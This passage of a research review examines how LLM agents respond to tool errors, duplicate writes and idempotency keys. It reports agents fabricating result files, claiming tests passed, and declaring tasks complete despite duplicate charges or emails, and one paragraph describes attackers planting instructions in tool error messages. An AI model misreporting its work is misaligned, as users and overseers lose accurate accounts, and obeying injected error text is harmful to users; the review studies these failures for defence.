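With the note in the request, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an unrecoverable error, and in 55 of 60 such episodes it called the same tool until it ran out of turns. Even when the note included the sentence "Do not call any tool again.", the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When Woo and colleagues instead kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

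They then tested all five presentations on new scenarios with all 13 models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors with the original error, 2 percent with the note in the request, and 100 percent with the follow-up note. The note in the request had made most models better at retrying, but it made this model keep going after errors where it had previously stopped correctly. The 8B Llama model stopped after 98 percent of unrecoverable errors with the follow-up note, but after none with either presentation that gave a new message and removed the failed call.

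Averaged over all error types, the follow-up note beat the note in the request by 3.9 points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the difference disappears. The follow-up note also made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's retry rate after transient errors from 100 to 82 percent. A developer would need to test a way of presenting errors on the model that will use it.

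### From single decisions to whole tasks

These scenarios are short and artificial, but Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. The follow-up note, which spelled out the correct action, raised the share of correct next actions from about 21 to 56 percent for Qwen3.6-35B and from about 23 to 58 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. Even with the note, both models got the next action wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

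To test complete tasks, the researchers built the follow-up note into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. In real use, errors don't come labelled by type, so the engine uses fixed rules to look for phrases such as "Service Unavailable" or "Forbidden". If no rule identifies the type, the engine leaves the conversation unchanged.

They first tried it on the ToolMaze tasks without substitute tools, where an agent should retry after a temporary error and stop after a lasting one:

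| Fault | 7–8B models, without notes | With notes | 32–70B models, without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary error | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Lasting error | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The average gain across the two kinds of error was 14.2 points for the three smaller models and 10.5 points for the two larger ones. Most of the smaller models' gain came from retrying.

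The rules gave correct guidance for only 30 percent of ToolMaze's errors and none for 66 percent. When the researchers gave the agent guidance based on the exact kind of every injected error, it scored a further 17 to 19 points higher. They put this guidance inside the error message, which had been the weaker position for most models in the earlier experiments. In this test, identifying the kind of failure seems to have mattered more than where the guidance appeared.

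On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the notes had no measurable effect (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). Detection can't be the main reason, because exact guidance did no better. These tasks may have left little room for improvement, because only the missing-tool error clearly lowered recovery in Kraishan's study. The engine's rules treat that error as ambiguous and add no note.

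The last test was small but closer to real work. Qwen Code, running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, had to fetch data from a service and write a result file in six code repositories. When the service refused access with a 403 error, the two models behaved as follows over 12 runs:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Final message mentioned the access problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average requests to the service | 5.8 | 1 |
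| Wrote a result file, which had to be fabricated | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The count of seven is generous because it comes from a keyword search. When Woo and colleagues read the seven messages, they found that one claimed the tests had passed and two reported the error but left a fabricated file behind. When the service instead failed twice with a 503 and then recovered, the notes raised Qwen3-32B's successes from three of six tasks to all six, but Qwen3-8B's fell from three to two. With so few tasks, that drop could easily be chance.

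### When a record of the failed call invites a repeat

Most harnesses keep the failed call in the conversation so that the model can learn from it. *Feedback That Backfires* tested this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that keeping the failed call made them more likely to write it again.

The study used a simulated office with 12 tools. It started from a correct call and introduced a predetermined mistake, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. It then measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after that call and its error message appeared in the conversation. Among four candidate calls (the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the average probability of the faulty call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they wrote the exact faulty call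 in 19 percent of cases after the failure, compared with none before it.

Two things could cause this increase. The model might copy text that is already in its context, or it might misunderstand the error. To separate them, the study kept the faulty call in the conversation but replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The change in the log-probability of repeating the call then splits into two parts:

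- *Copying effect:* log-probability with the call and the neutral reply, minus log-probability before the call.
- *Message effect:* log-probability with the call and the error, minus log-probability with the call and the neutral reply.

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying effect was 11.7 and the message effect was 2.2, for a total of 13.9. The message effect would be negative if the error discouraged repeats. Across the study, copying accounted for 83 percent of the increase. In a second set of tasks, where models repaired short programs, real Python errors slightly discouraged repeats, but the copying effect was far larger.

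This explains why rewording the error had so little effect in these models. Shortening it to a category name didn't clearly change the chance of a repeat, nor did adding the tool's expected arguments and a hint. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help either. Quoting the faulty call again in the error made a repeat slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed most of the effect.

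The study also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error | 31% | 42% |
| Kept them and added "do not repeat" | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Kept them and blocked the model from writing the same text | 8% | 42% |
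| Deleted the call and error | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repeated calls. It restored the exact context that had produced the faulty call, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same call again. Woo and colleagues' notes avoid this problem by keeping a description of the failure after the call is removed. However, reducing repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. The model often wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a call, and no change to the error record could fix that.

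These results may not apply to large models. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, mainly because the larger models copied less. A straight line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when a single model is left out. The study warns against relying on the figure.

Woo and colleagues later repeated the measurement on their own scenarios and found that the average effect had already reversed in models of 3B to 70B parameters. The record of a failure made the model *less* likely to repeat the failed call on average, although it still made a repeat more likely in about 12 percent of cases. Avoiding a repeat helps when the call was faulty, as every failed call in *Feedback That Backfires* was, but not after a transient error, when the agent should send the same call again. The reversed effect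 may partly explain why models such as Qwen3-8B readily corrected calls but hardly ever repeated one.

### Does a more detailed error help?

Two studies seem to conflict on whether a detailed message is worth the effort. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports a large benefit. The models played 50 short text-adventure games by writing a plan of up to four commands. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to four attempts in total.

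In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The original error gave only the number of the invalid command. A fuller version added its exact position in the plan and the rejected text, "open chest". The fullest version also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including the one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

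| Feedback after a failed plan | Games solved, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Position, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information as labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

These totals include games won on the first attempt, before the model had received any feedback. Among the games it lost on the first attempt, the Qwen model went on to win 6 of 42 with the original error and 27 of 41 with the fullest version. Nearly all of the benefit came from the list of allowed commands, and prose worked about as well as labelled fields. More attempts didn't make up for a poor message. With the original error, Qwen solved four of a subset of 15 games whether it had four attempts or eight.

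Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, found almost no benefit from richer feedback. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on translating questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. When a query failed, the model received either the raw database error or a hint written by another model call after a check against the database's structure. On the 1,917 queries that needed correction, 19.9 percent of results matched the reference with raw errors and 20.9 percent with hints.

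A small benefit remains possible. On the 214 queries where the researchers could compare full results, they could rule out only a benefit larger than about 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite a study by Tomczak on another set of Cypher questions, where a plain statement of the error led to nearly as many corrections as the most detailed feedback.

The choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Ray and Goyal's 8B and 14B models gained 42 and 44 points. In the Cypher study, the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 13.7 percent with both kinds of feedback. No model was tested in both studies, though, so this comparison is indirect.

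The quality of the original error is only part of the explanation. "Command 1 is not admissible" is vaguer than a database error that points to a function Cypher doesn't have. But when Ray and Goyal added the position and the rejected command to the vaguer message, one model solved only four more games and the other only one more.

The results are better explained by what the model already knew. In the games, the allowed commands depend on details such as whether a chest is open, and the original error doesn't reveal them. In the Cypher study, the prompt included the database's structure and the earlier failed queries with both kinds of feedback, so the model could look up the valid names itself and the hint added little. The result from *Feedback That Backfires* also fits this explanation, because the longer error failed to reduce repeats when the prompt already contained the tool descriptions.

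Neither study tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by removing the database structure from the Cypher prompt, or by giving the game's allowed commands before the first plan. Prokopiou and colleagues also did not test how a model does when it learns only that its query failed, so their results show that raw errors are nearly as good as elaborate hints, but not how much the raw errors help.

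### Typed tool descriptions

Developers can also try to prevent malformed calls by describing each tool more strictly. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared three versions of the same rules. The first described them in ordinary prose. The second used JSON Schema, a format that specifies the type and allowed values of every argument. The third used the same schemas and also returned a detailed error for each invalid argument.

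| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by almost a third, but the total number of wasted calls hardly changed, going from 6.9 to 6.8 per run if no call falls into two categories. The model mostly replaced malformed calls with valid ones that achieved nothing.

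The detailed errors made no difference to any of these averages. This is only weak evidence against detailed errors, because the experiment used a single 0.5B model on eight tasks and the model never solved any of them. A model that can't choose a useful call may not benefit from being told how to format one.

### When the guidance is wrong

Models follow such advice readily, so wrong advice can mislead them. Woo and colleagues' rules gave wrong guidance for 3.9 percent of ToolMaze's errors, or about one in nine of the errors that received any guidance. Each time, the rules classified a permanent error as transient, so the agent read that a retry should succeed, although no retry could.

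The engine can repeat this mistake because it classifies each new failure from its text, without counting earlier attempts. If a service stays down and keeps returning a 503, the engine encourages a retry after the tenth failure just as it did after the first, even though, by the retry calculation earlier in this report, several failed retries should make the agent doubt that the problem is temporary. Nobody has yet measured how many extra calls this causes, because none of these experiments deliberately gave agents false guidance.

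Treating a correct result as a failure causes a different kind of error. Prokopiou and colleagues' system prompts the model to rewrite any query that returns nothing, but an empty result was the right answer for 230 of the 1,917 queries it tried to correct. When given raw database errors, the models replaced 54 of those correct empty results with non-empty, wrong ones. Each of the 54 received full marks on one of the study's scores. The customer lookup that returns a 404 carries the same risk. If the customer doesn't exist, a message that prompts another attempt may lead the agent to the wrong person's record.

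Moving error text into a user message also creates a security risk, because models generally give more weight to a user's words than to a tool's output. An attacker who controls a tool could write instructions into its error message, and the harness would pass them to the model as if the user had written them. Woo and colleagues noted this risk but did not test it.

Retry advice is most dangerous when the call changes something. For many tools, the engine's rules classify a timeout or an HTTP 500 error as transient, so if the $40 payment timed out, the engine would encourage the agent to charge the customer again. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting such advice to read-only calls, calls known to be idempotent, and calls that the service protects against duplicates. Their engine can't check any of these conditions, and they did not measure side effects.

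## Experiments that check what a failed write actually did

Researchers study what happens after a write fails by simulating the services the agent uses. They record every action the services carry out in an *effect ledger*, which the agent can't see, and compare it with the task to find actions that are missing, repeated or half-finished.

The results depend mostly on whether the agent can tell what the write did by reading the data back right after the error. The strongest models rarely repeat an action when they can tell, but repeat actions in more than half of cases when they can't. In those cases, letting the agent send an idempotency key helps far more than using a better model.

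### Identical errors with different outcomes

*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) pairs two runs in which the agent sees the same timeout error. The service carries out the action before the timeout in one run but not in the other. An agent therefore can't do well on both by always retrying blindly, which works when the request never reaches the service, or by never retrying, which works when only the reply is lost. Li reports that Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates, and that they retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the action's status or reuse a stable key. The study didn't cover half-completed writes or services where new data takes time to appear.

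Li's LIMBO uses the same pairing and adds those cases. It simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent announces a release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary, and LIMBO injects a fault into one chosen write. The two error responses in a pair are byte-for-byte identical, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount in both cases.

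Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones. The agents couldn't tell the paired situations apart. Their first action after a timeout was the same in 87 percent of pairs, compared with 82 percent for two runs of an identical situation.

An episode counts as an *exactly-once success* if every required action happened and none happened too often. A second charge that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate. Agents could also wait, or ask a simulated on-call operator who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

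### When a read-back can settle the question

The table shows how often agents produced a duplicate under four faults:

| What the agent saw | What the service did | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Carried out the write, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| HTTP 500 error | Carried out the write | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | Carried out the write 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
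| Success | Carried out the write twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier group includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li reports the much older GPT-4.1 separately because it completed only 87 percent of its runs.

The frontier models almost never repeated a write after a lost reply, because they nearly always checked first. When the service hadn't carried out the request, agents still completed the task in 99 percent of episodes.

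A 500 error misled agents more than a timeout did, probably because it looks like a definite failure. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error and sent the email again without searching the sent folder. Both emails went out, and the agent reported the task as completed.

Every LIMBO task behind these rates ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate on faults that a read-back can resolve rose from 12 to 22 percent. It rose from 29 to 51 percent for the weaker models and from 4 to 7 percent for the frontier models. Removing the tool descriptions' statements about how long new data takes to appear also raised the duplicate rate, from 22 to 34 percent in a matched set of episodes.

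Agents were no more careful when an action couldn't be undone. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6 percent of episodes, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible ones, though the difference could be chance.

### When the read-back comes too early

A request that is still in flight defeats the same careful behaviour, as one run with Claude Opus 5.5 shows:

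1. The agent publishes a release announcement on LinkedIn, and the call times out.
2. It lists the recent LinkedIn posts and doesn't find the announcement.
3. It publishes the announcement again, and this call succeeds.
4. It opens the ticket, emails the team and reports the task as completed.
5. Ninety seconds after the first call, the original post appears as well.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write still produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services with a read lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. The lag starts only when the service carries out the write, as in the $40 payment example, so these agents checked too early.

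Among the frontier models, the duplicate rate on this fault ranged from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7. In the LinkedIn task above, Astra asked the operator what had happened, and the announcement appeared only once. Agents that never repeated the write succeeded in 99 percent of 84 episodes, because the original request eventually went through. If the request had been lost, not repeating it would have left the task undone.

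Frontier models produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check a write. On a platform that doesn't let the agent list its posts, they asked the operator in 87 percent of the episodes in which the service carried out the write despite an error. The duplicate rate there was 13 percent, compared with 28 to 31 percent for non-idempotent writes that they could check. Li concludes that a read path that can't show late effects is worse than no read path. However, the simulated operator always answers correctly and takes 15 minutes to reply, which also gives a 90-second request time to finish. A real operator may not be able to see what the service did.

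The double-delivery rate of 74 percent is weak evidence about the agents' judgement. The agents received an ordinary success message, so they had no reason to check, and nearly every model had the same rate. The remaining episodes mostly involved writes that accepted a key or had the same effect when repeated.

### Offering a key on every write

In LIMBO's standard setup, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li also tested a version in which every non-idempotent write accepts one. In that version, four models attached keys in 98 percent of the episodes with faults, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The rate fell from 61 to 9 percent for requests still in flight and from 74 to 7 percent for double deliveries.

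Waiting was a good substitute for a key only when the delay was short and predictable. Li tested software that intercepts a repeated write, waits for a set time after the original request, and then checks before letting the repeat through. The table compares this method with keys, first for the fixed 90-second delay and then for delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. The times are simulated averages per episode.

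| Setup | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Keys fell short of 100 percent because some agents used them incorrectly. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those retries produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates. According to Li, *IdempotencyBench* (Swamy, 2026), which uses scripted agents instead of language models, had already found that a key protects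 a write only if it stays the same across retries.

The wording around a key can also mislead a model. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the original request's valid key and a second key that wouldn't prevent a duplicate. When the prompt labeled the second key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt labeled it an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covers four tasks with a single decision in each, but it suggests that the harness should keep track of the valid key.

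In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested keys that software calculates from the task and the tool's arguments, so the model can't lose or change them. They ran each task with and without a fault, and measured recovery only on tasks the agent had completed without the fault, to separate poor recovery from an inability to do the task. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 by making the service carry out a write and then lose its reply.

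The agents recovered in 33 percent of these trials when only three of the 12 workflows supported keys, and in 97 percent, with no duplicates, when all 12 did. Most of the 21 remaining failures happened before any tool call, because the model's response was empty or invalid.

### Software that retries or checks for the agent

Li simulated a client library that retries failed calls up to three times before returning an error to the model, and exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent. When the reply to an unprotected write was lost, the retry always created a duplicate before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

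Results from UndoBench support this finding. When software automatically repeated failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs had duplicates in 66 percent of trials with a lost reply. In LIMBO, where the same model decided how to respond to failures, it produced duplicates in 14 percent of episodes with a lost reply, a misleading 500 error or a partly completed batch. The tasks differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Gemini usually checks whether a write succeeded before repeating it, while the retry software doesn't.

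The obvious improvement is for the software to check whether a failed write took effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a wrapper that does this, using Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent on the invoice task.

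The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the prompt told the comparison agent to retry failed calls without checking. The test therefore compares a good rule with a bad one and doesn't show what the model would have done without either. It is also small, with 25 runs per setting. The paper claims a significant reduction in all six settings, but by its own figures the reduction isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold in two of them.

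Li added a similar wrapper to agents that could decide for themselves, but it made almost no difference. Exactly-once success stayed at 77 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59 to 62 percent for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. A more elaborate version, which Li calls a guard, also attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the read lag, and blocks repeats it can't verify. The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to 76 percent, but Opus stayed at 77.

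The guard made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling requests that were still pending. It adds a note telling the model that the guard will check before any identical retry. With this note, Sol asked the operator in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12 percent, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. The guard's check was no better than Sol's own at detecting a pending request, so the note was falsely reassuring.

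The harness mattered much less. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had duplicate rates of 27 to 30 percent, compared with 26 percent for the minimal harness. Li gave them all the same extra instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible, so they may differ more in ordinary use.

### Half-finished writes

A write can also stop partway. In LIMBO's batch task, the agent sends four database rows in one call, the service inserts the first two, and the call times out. The agent should query the table and send only the two missing rows. If it resends the whole batch, the first two appear twice.

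In the four-model comparison, agents produced duplicates in 25 percent of these episodes. They produced none when the guard was on or when the batch accepted a key, which lets a batch repeated with the same key resume where it stopped. These rates are very uncertain because only one of the roughly 34 writes that faults could hit was a batch, so 25 percent probably means one duplicate in four runs. Almost every episode in this comparison ended with all the required records in place.

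Sah and colleagues tested harder cases, in which the agent can't repair the damage by sending whatever is missing. They interrupted four workflows partway through a change: a database migration, a file upload in several parts, a cloud deployment and a Git operation. The table shows recovery on the same four workflows when the fault came before, during or after the change:

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, reply lost |
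|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the fault came before anything had changed, the methods did equally well, because a plain retry was safe. When it came during the change, repeating the call never worked, with or without a key, because a key identifies a call but can't repair a half-changed system.

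All of the 26 percent came from the cloud deployment. The check found that the new version of the service was already running, so the agent skipped the second deployment and moved on to switching traffic over. The agent recovered in every such trial in which it could do the task when there was no fault.

The other three workflows failed for different reasons. The interrupted Git operation had left a lock file behind, which blocked further commands. The upload service's status query didn't show parts that had already arrived. The database had created some tables, but its records of the migration didn't show them. For a check to help, the agent needs to be able to see the unfinished work and have a permitted way to repair it.

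### Preventing a duplicate without knowing the outcome

Xu studied the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu collected 96 model responses for 24 cases, then replayed the proposed actions through several versions of one runtime while injecting faults, with no live model running. Each version received the same actions, so differences between versions can't come from the model's choices. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another.

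The full version handles an action in four steps:

1. It checks that the agent has permission.
2. It writes the planned action to a permanent log.
3. It sends the action with an idempotency key.
4. If it crashes before recording the result, it asks the receiving service what happened.

Across 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. The simpler versions didn't repeat actions in all 200 tests partly because some actions can't succeed twice. For example, in a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, a repeated request to move a case failed because the case had already left its starting state. Xu also counts a repeated ticket update as a duplicate even if the ticket ends up the same, so not all of the 117 are harmful.

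The 100 unresolved crashes mentioned earlier occurred with only the fourth step turned off. The keys still prevented duplicates, but the runtime hadn't recovered, because it couldn't report to the user what had happened or continue with steps that depended on the action. With the fourth step on, it resolved all 100 crashes.

Besides querying the service, resending the action with the same key might have shown what the failed write did, as in Li's second proposition. When Xu's runtime receives the request again, it reports the unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it.

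The action log matters for a similar reason. When Xu removed the log and the features that depend on it, the keys still prevented duplicates, but all 170 actions in the relevant tests took effect without leaving a completed record in the runtime. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, 3 instead of 21 on Windows and 42 instead of 319 on a faster Linux machine. The typical extra delay on Windows was about 0.09 seconds. This hardly matters to a single agent that needs several seconds to choose each action, but a server running many agents could reach the throughput limit. The full version also does not mark an action as finished without a saved record of the evidence. When Xu made saving that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

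Xu's results can't show what a model would do after reading that an outcome is ambiguous. They come from a single runtime, compared with simpler versions that Xu built, and the study is not peer reviewed. The Windows and Linux runs used the same 24 cases, so their close agreement isn't independent confirmation. LIMBO does test live models' choices, but it simulates the services and injects the faults deliberately, so its rates don't show how often duplicates happen in real use.

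### Duplicates that agents report as success

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them. In 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain, although the final report had a field for this. A user reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

The agents couldn't have known about many of these duplicates. Li's published rates imply that nearly half came from double deliveries, where the agent saw only a success message. In other cases the original request was still pending, so the duplicate may not have existed yet when the agent wrote its report. But there the agent knew that the call had timed out and that it had retried, so it could have listed the action as uncertain.

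### Undoing an action

If an agent can't finish a sequence of actions, it may be able to undo the steps it has completed. An agent that has booked a flight but can't get a hotel room could cancel the flight. Database researchers call a sequence with a planned reversal for each step a *saga*, and the reversals *compensating actions*.

The software company WSO2 proposes keeping a recovery log while the model works, then using it to reverse completed steps after a failure. It claims this guarantees that no unexpected side effects remain, provided that the actions can be reversed or compensated for and the failures can be detected. Both conditions exclude important cases, since an agent can't unsend an email, and agents in LIMBO usually didn't detect the duplicates they had caused, so they wouldn't have known to refund them.

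Sah and colleagues tested only a restricted form of this approach. Their method kept a local log of the agent's calls, but it could not reverse an action or check with the service what had happened, so it fell back on retrying. With two small Llama models, it recovered from lost replies in 44 percent of trials, compared with 43 percent for plain retries. With Gemini and GLM, it never recovered from a half-finished change. They excluded full sagas because the benchmark doesn't give agents any prepared reversals, so these results don't show how well an agent would do with them.

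## Experiments that check the final answer given to the user

A failed task does less harm if the agent reports the failure, because the user can then wait, try another source or do the job by hand. Several experiments test whether agents do this by comparing the agent's final message with the correct answer or with what its tools returned.

Agents are much more truthful after a clear error than after a reply that looks normal but is missing some data. Even so, a clear error doesn't guarantee an honest report. In Woo and colleagues' coding test, agents without notes fabricated a result file in five of 12 runs when a service refused access. Some kinds of request also make false reports far more common.

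### Grading 2,100 answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents real files, real databases and a small web server. When a task needed a forbidden file, for example, the operating system itself blocked access to it. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, has eight tools and 30 tasks. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. Every task has a known answer and a planned way around the fault.

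In each faulty run, the researchers injected one of nine faults into one chosen call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, and the other six faults never cleared. Four models each made 525 faulty runs, for a total of 2,100. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct answer and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A right answer reached through a workaround counted as correct, and any wrong or unsupported value counted as fabricated.

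| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of answers that weren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Haiku and DeepSeek had similar success rates, so a benchmark that measures only success would rate them almost equally. But Haiku fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek. When Haiku didn't get the right answer, it was about as likely to assert a wrong one as to admit failure.

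Both kinds of failure are broader than their names suggest. A simple arithmetic mistake counts as fabrication, and the paper doesn't report how often such mistakes occur in its fault-free runs. An agent that runs out of steps without writing an answer counts as an honest failure, although the user learns very little from it.

### Denied access and missing rows

The type of fault made a large difference to how agents failed:

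| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

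In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents usually admitted failure after a permission denial. They seldom found another way to get the answer, partly because the researchers stopped them from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers removed that restriction, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. On a real system, changing the permissions might exceed the agent's authority, so admitting failure could be the better outcome.

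Partial data led to the most fabrication. In one run, an agent had to add up the revenue in a dataset, but the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error. The agent added these correctly and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750, and nothing in the answer would lead the user to suspect that about a third of the revenue was missing. To catch the problem, the agent would have had to compare the number of rows it received with the number in the dataset.

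The 38.3 percent fabrication rate probably understates how often agents fabricate when they receive partial data. The fault changed the data in only 223 of the 324 runs meant to test it. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call or the reply had nothing to cut, such as when it was a single row. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications happened in those 223 runs, the rate would be 56 percent.

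Kaynar and colleagues found that the fault explains about 6 percent of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the model about 4 percent. They conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Why fabrication was concentrated in runs with few retries

An agent might be expected to make up an answer after many failed attempts, when it is running out of steps. The runs with lasting faults showed the opposite:

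| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears and bases its answer on that data, so it never has a reason to retry.

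Much of the pattern arises because the table includes only retries of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns a truncated or malformed reply appears to have succeeded, so nearly all runs with such replies fall into the top row, however the agent behaved. Judging by the published rates, these runs account for about 180 of that row's 274 fabrications. Without them, the row's fabrication rate drops to about 14 percent, close to the 12 percent for two retries. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried. The table is therefore poor evidence that retrying makes an agent more honest.

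A separate test gives better support for silent ingestion. Kaynar and colleagues broke the same call in the same tasks and changed only what it returned:

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

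With a clear error message, fabrication fell by 19 percentage points and correct answers rose by about as much, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Presumably, agents that knew the call had failed looked for another way to get the answer. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25 percent to zero, but that of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell only from 37 to 33 percent.

The researchers also removed the agents' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Correct answers stayed at about 45 percent, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, so agents were fabricating answers where they would otherwise have admitted failure. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38 to 52 percent. Reasoning seems to help agents notice that a result looks incomplete, although they still often missed it.

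### An honesty instruction and a monitor

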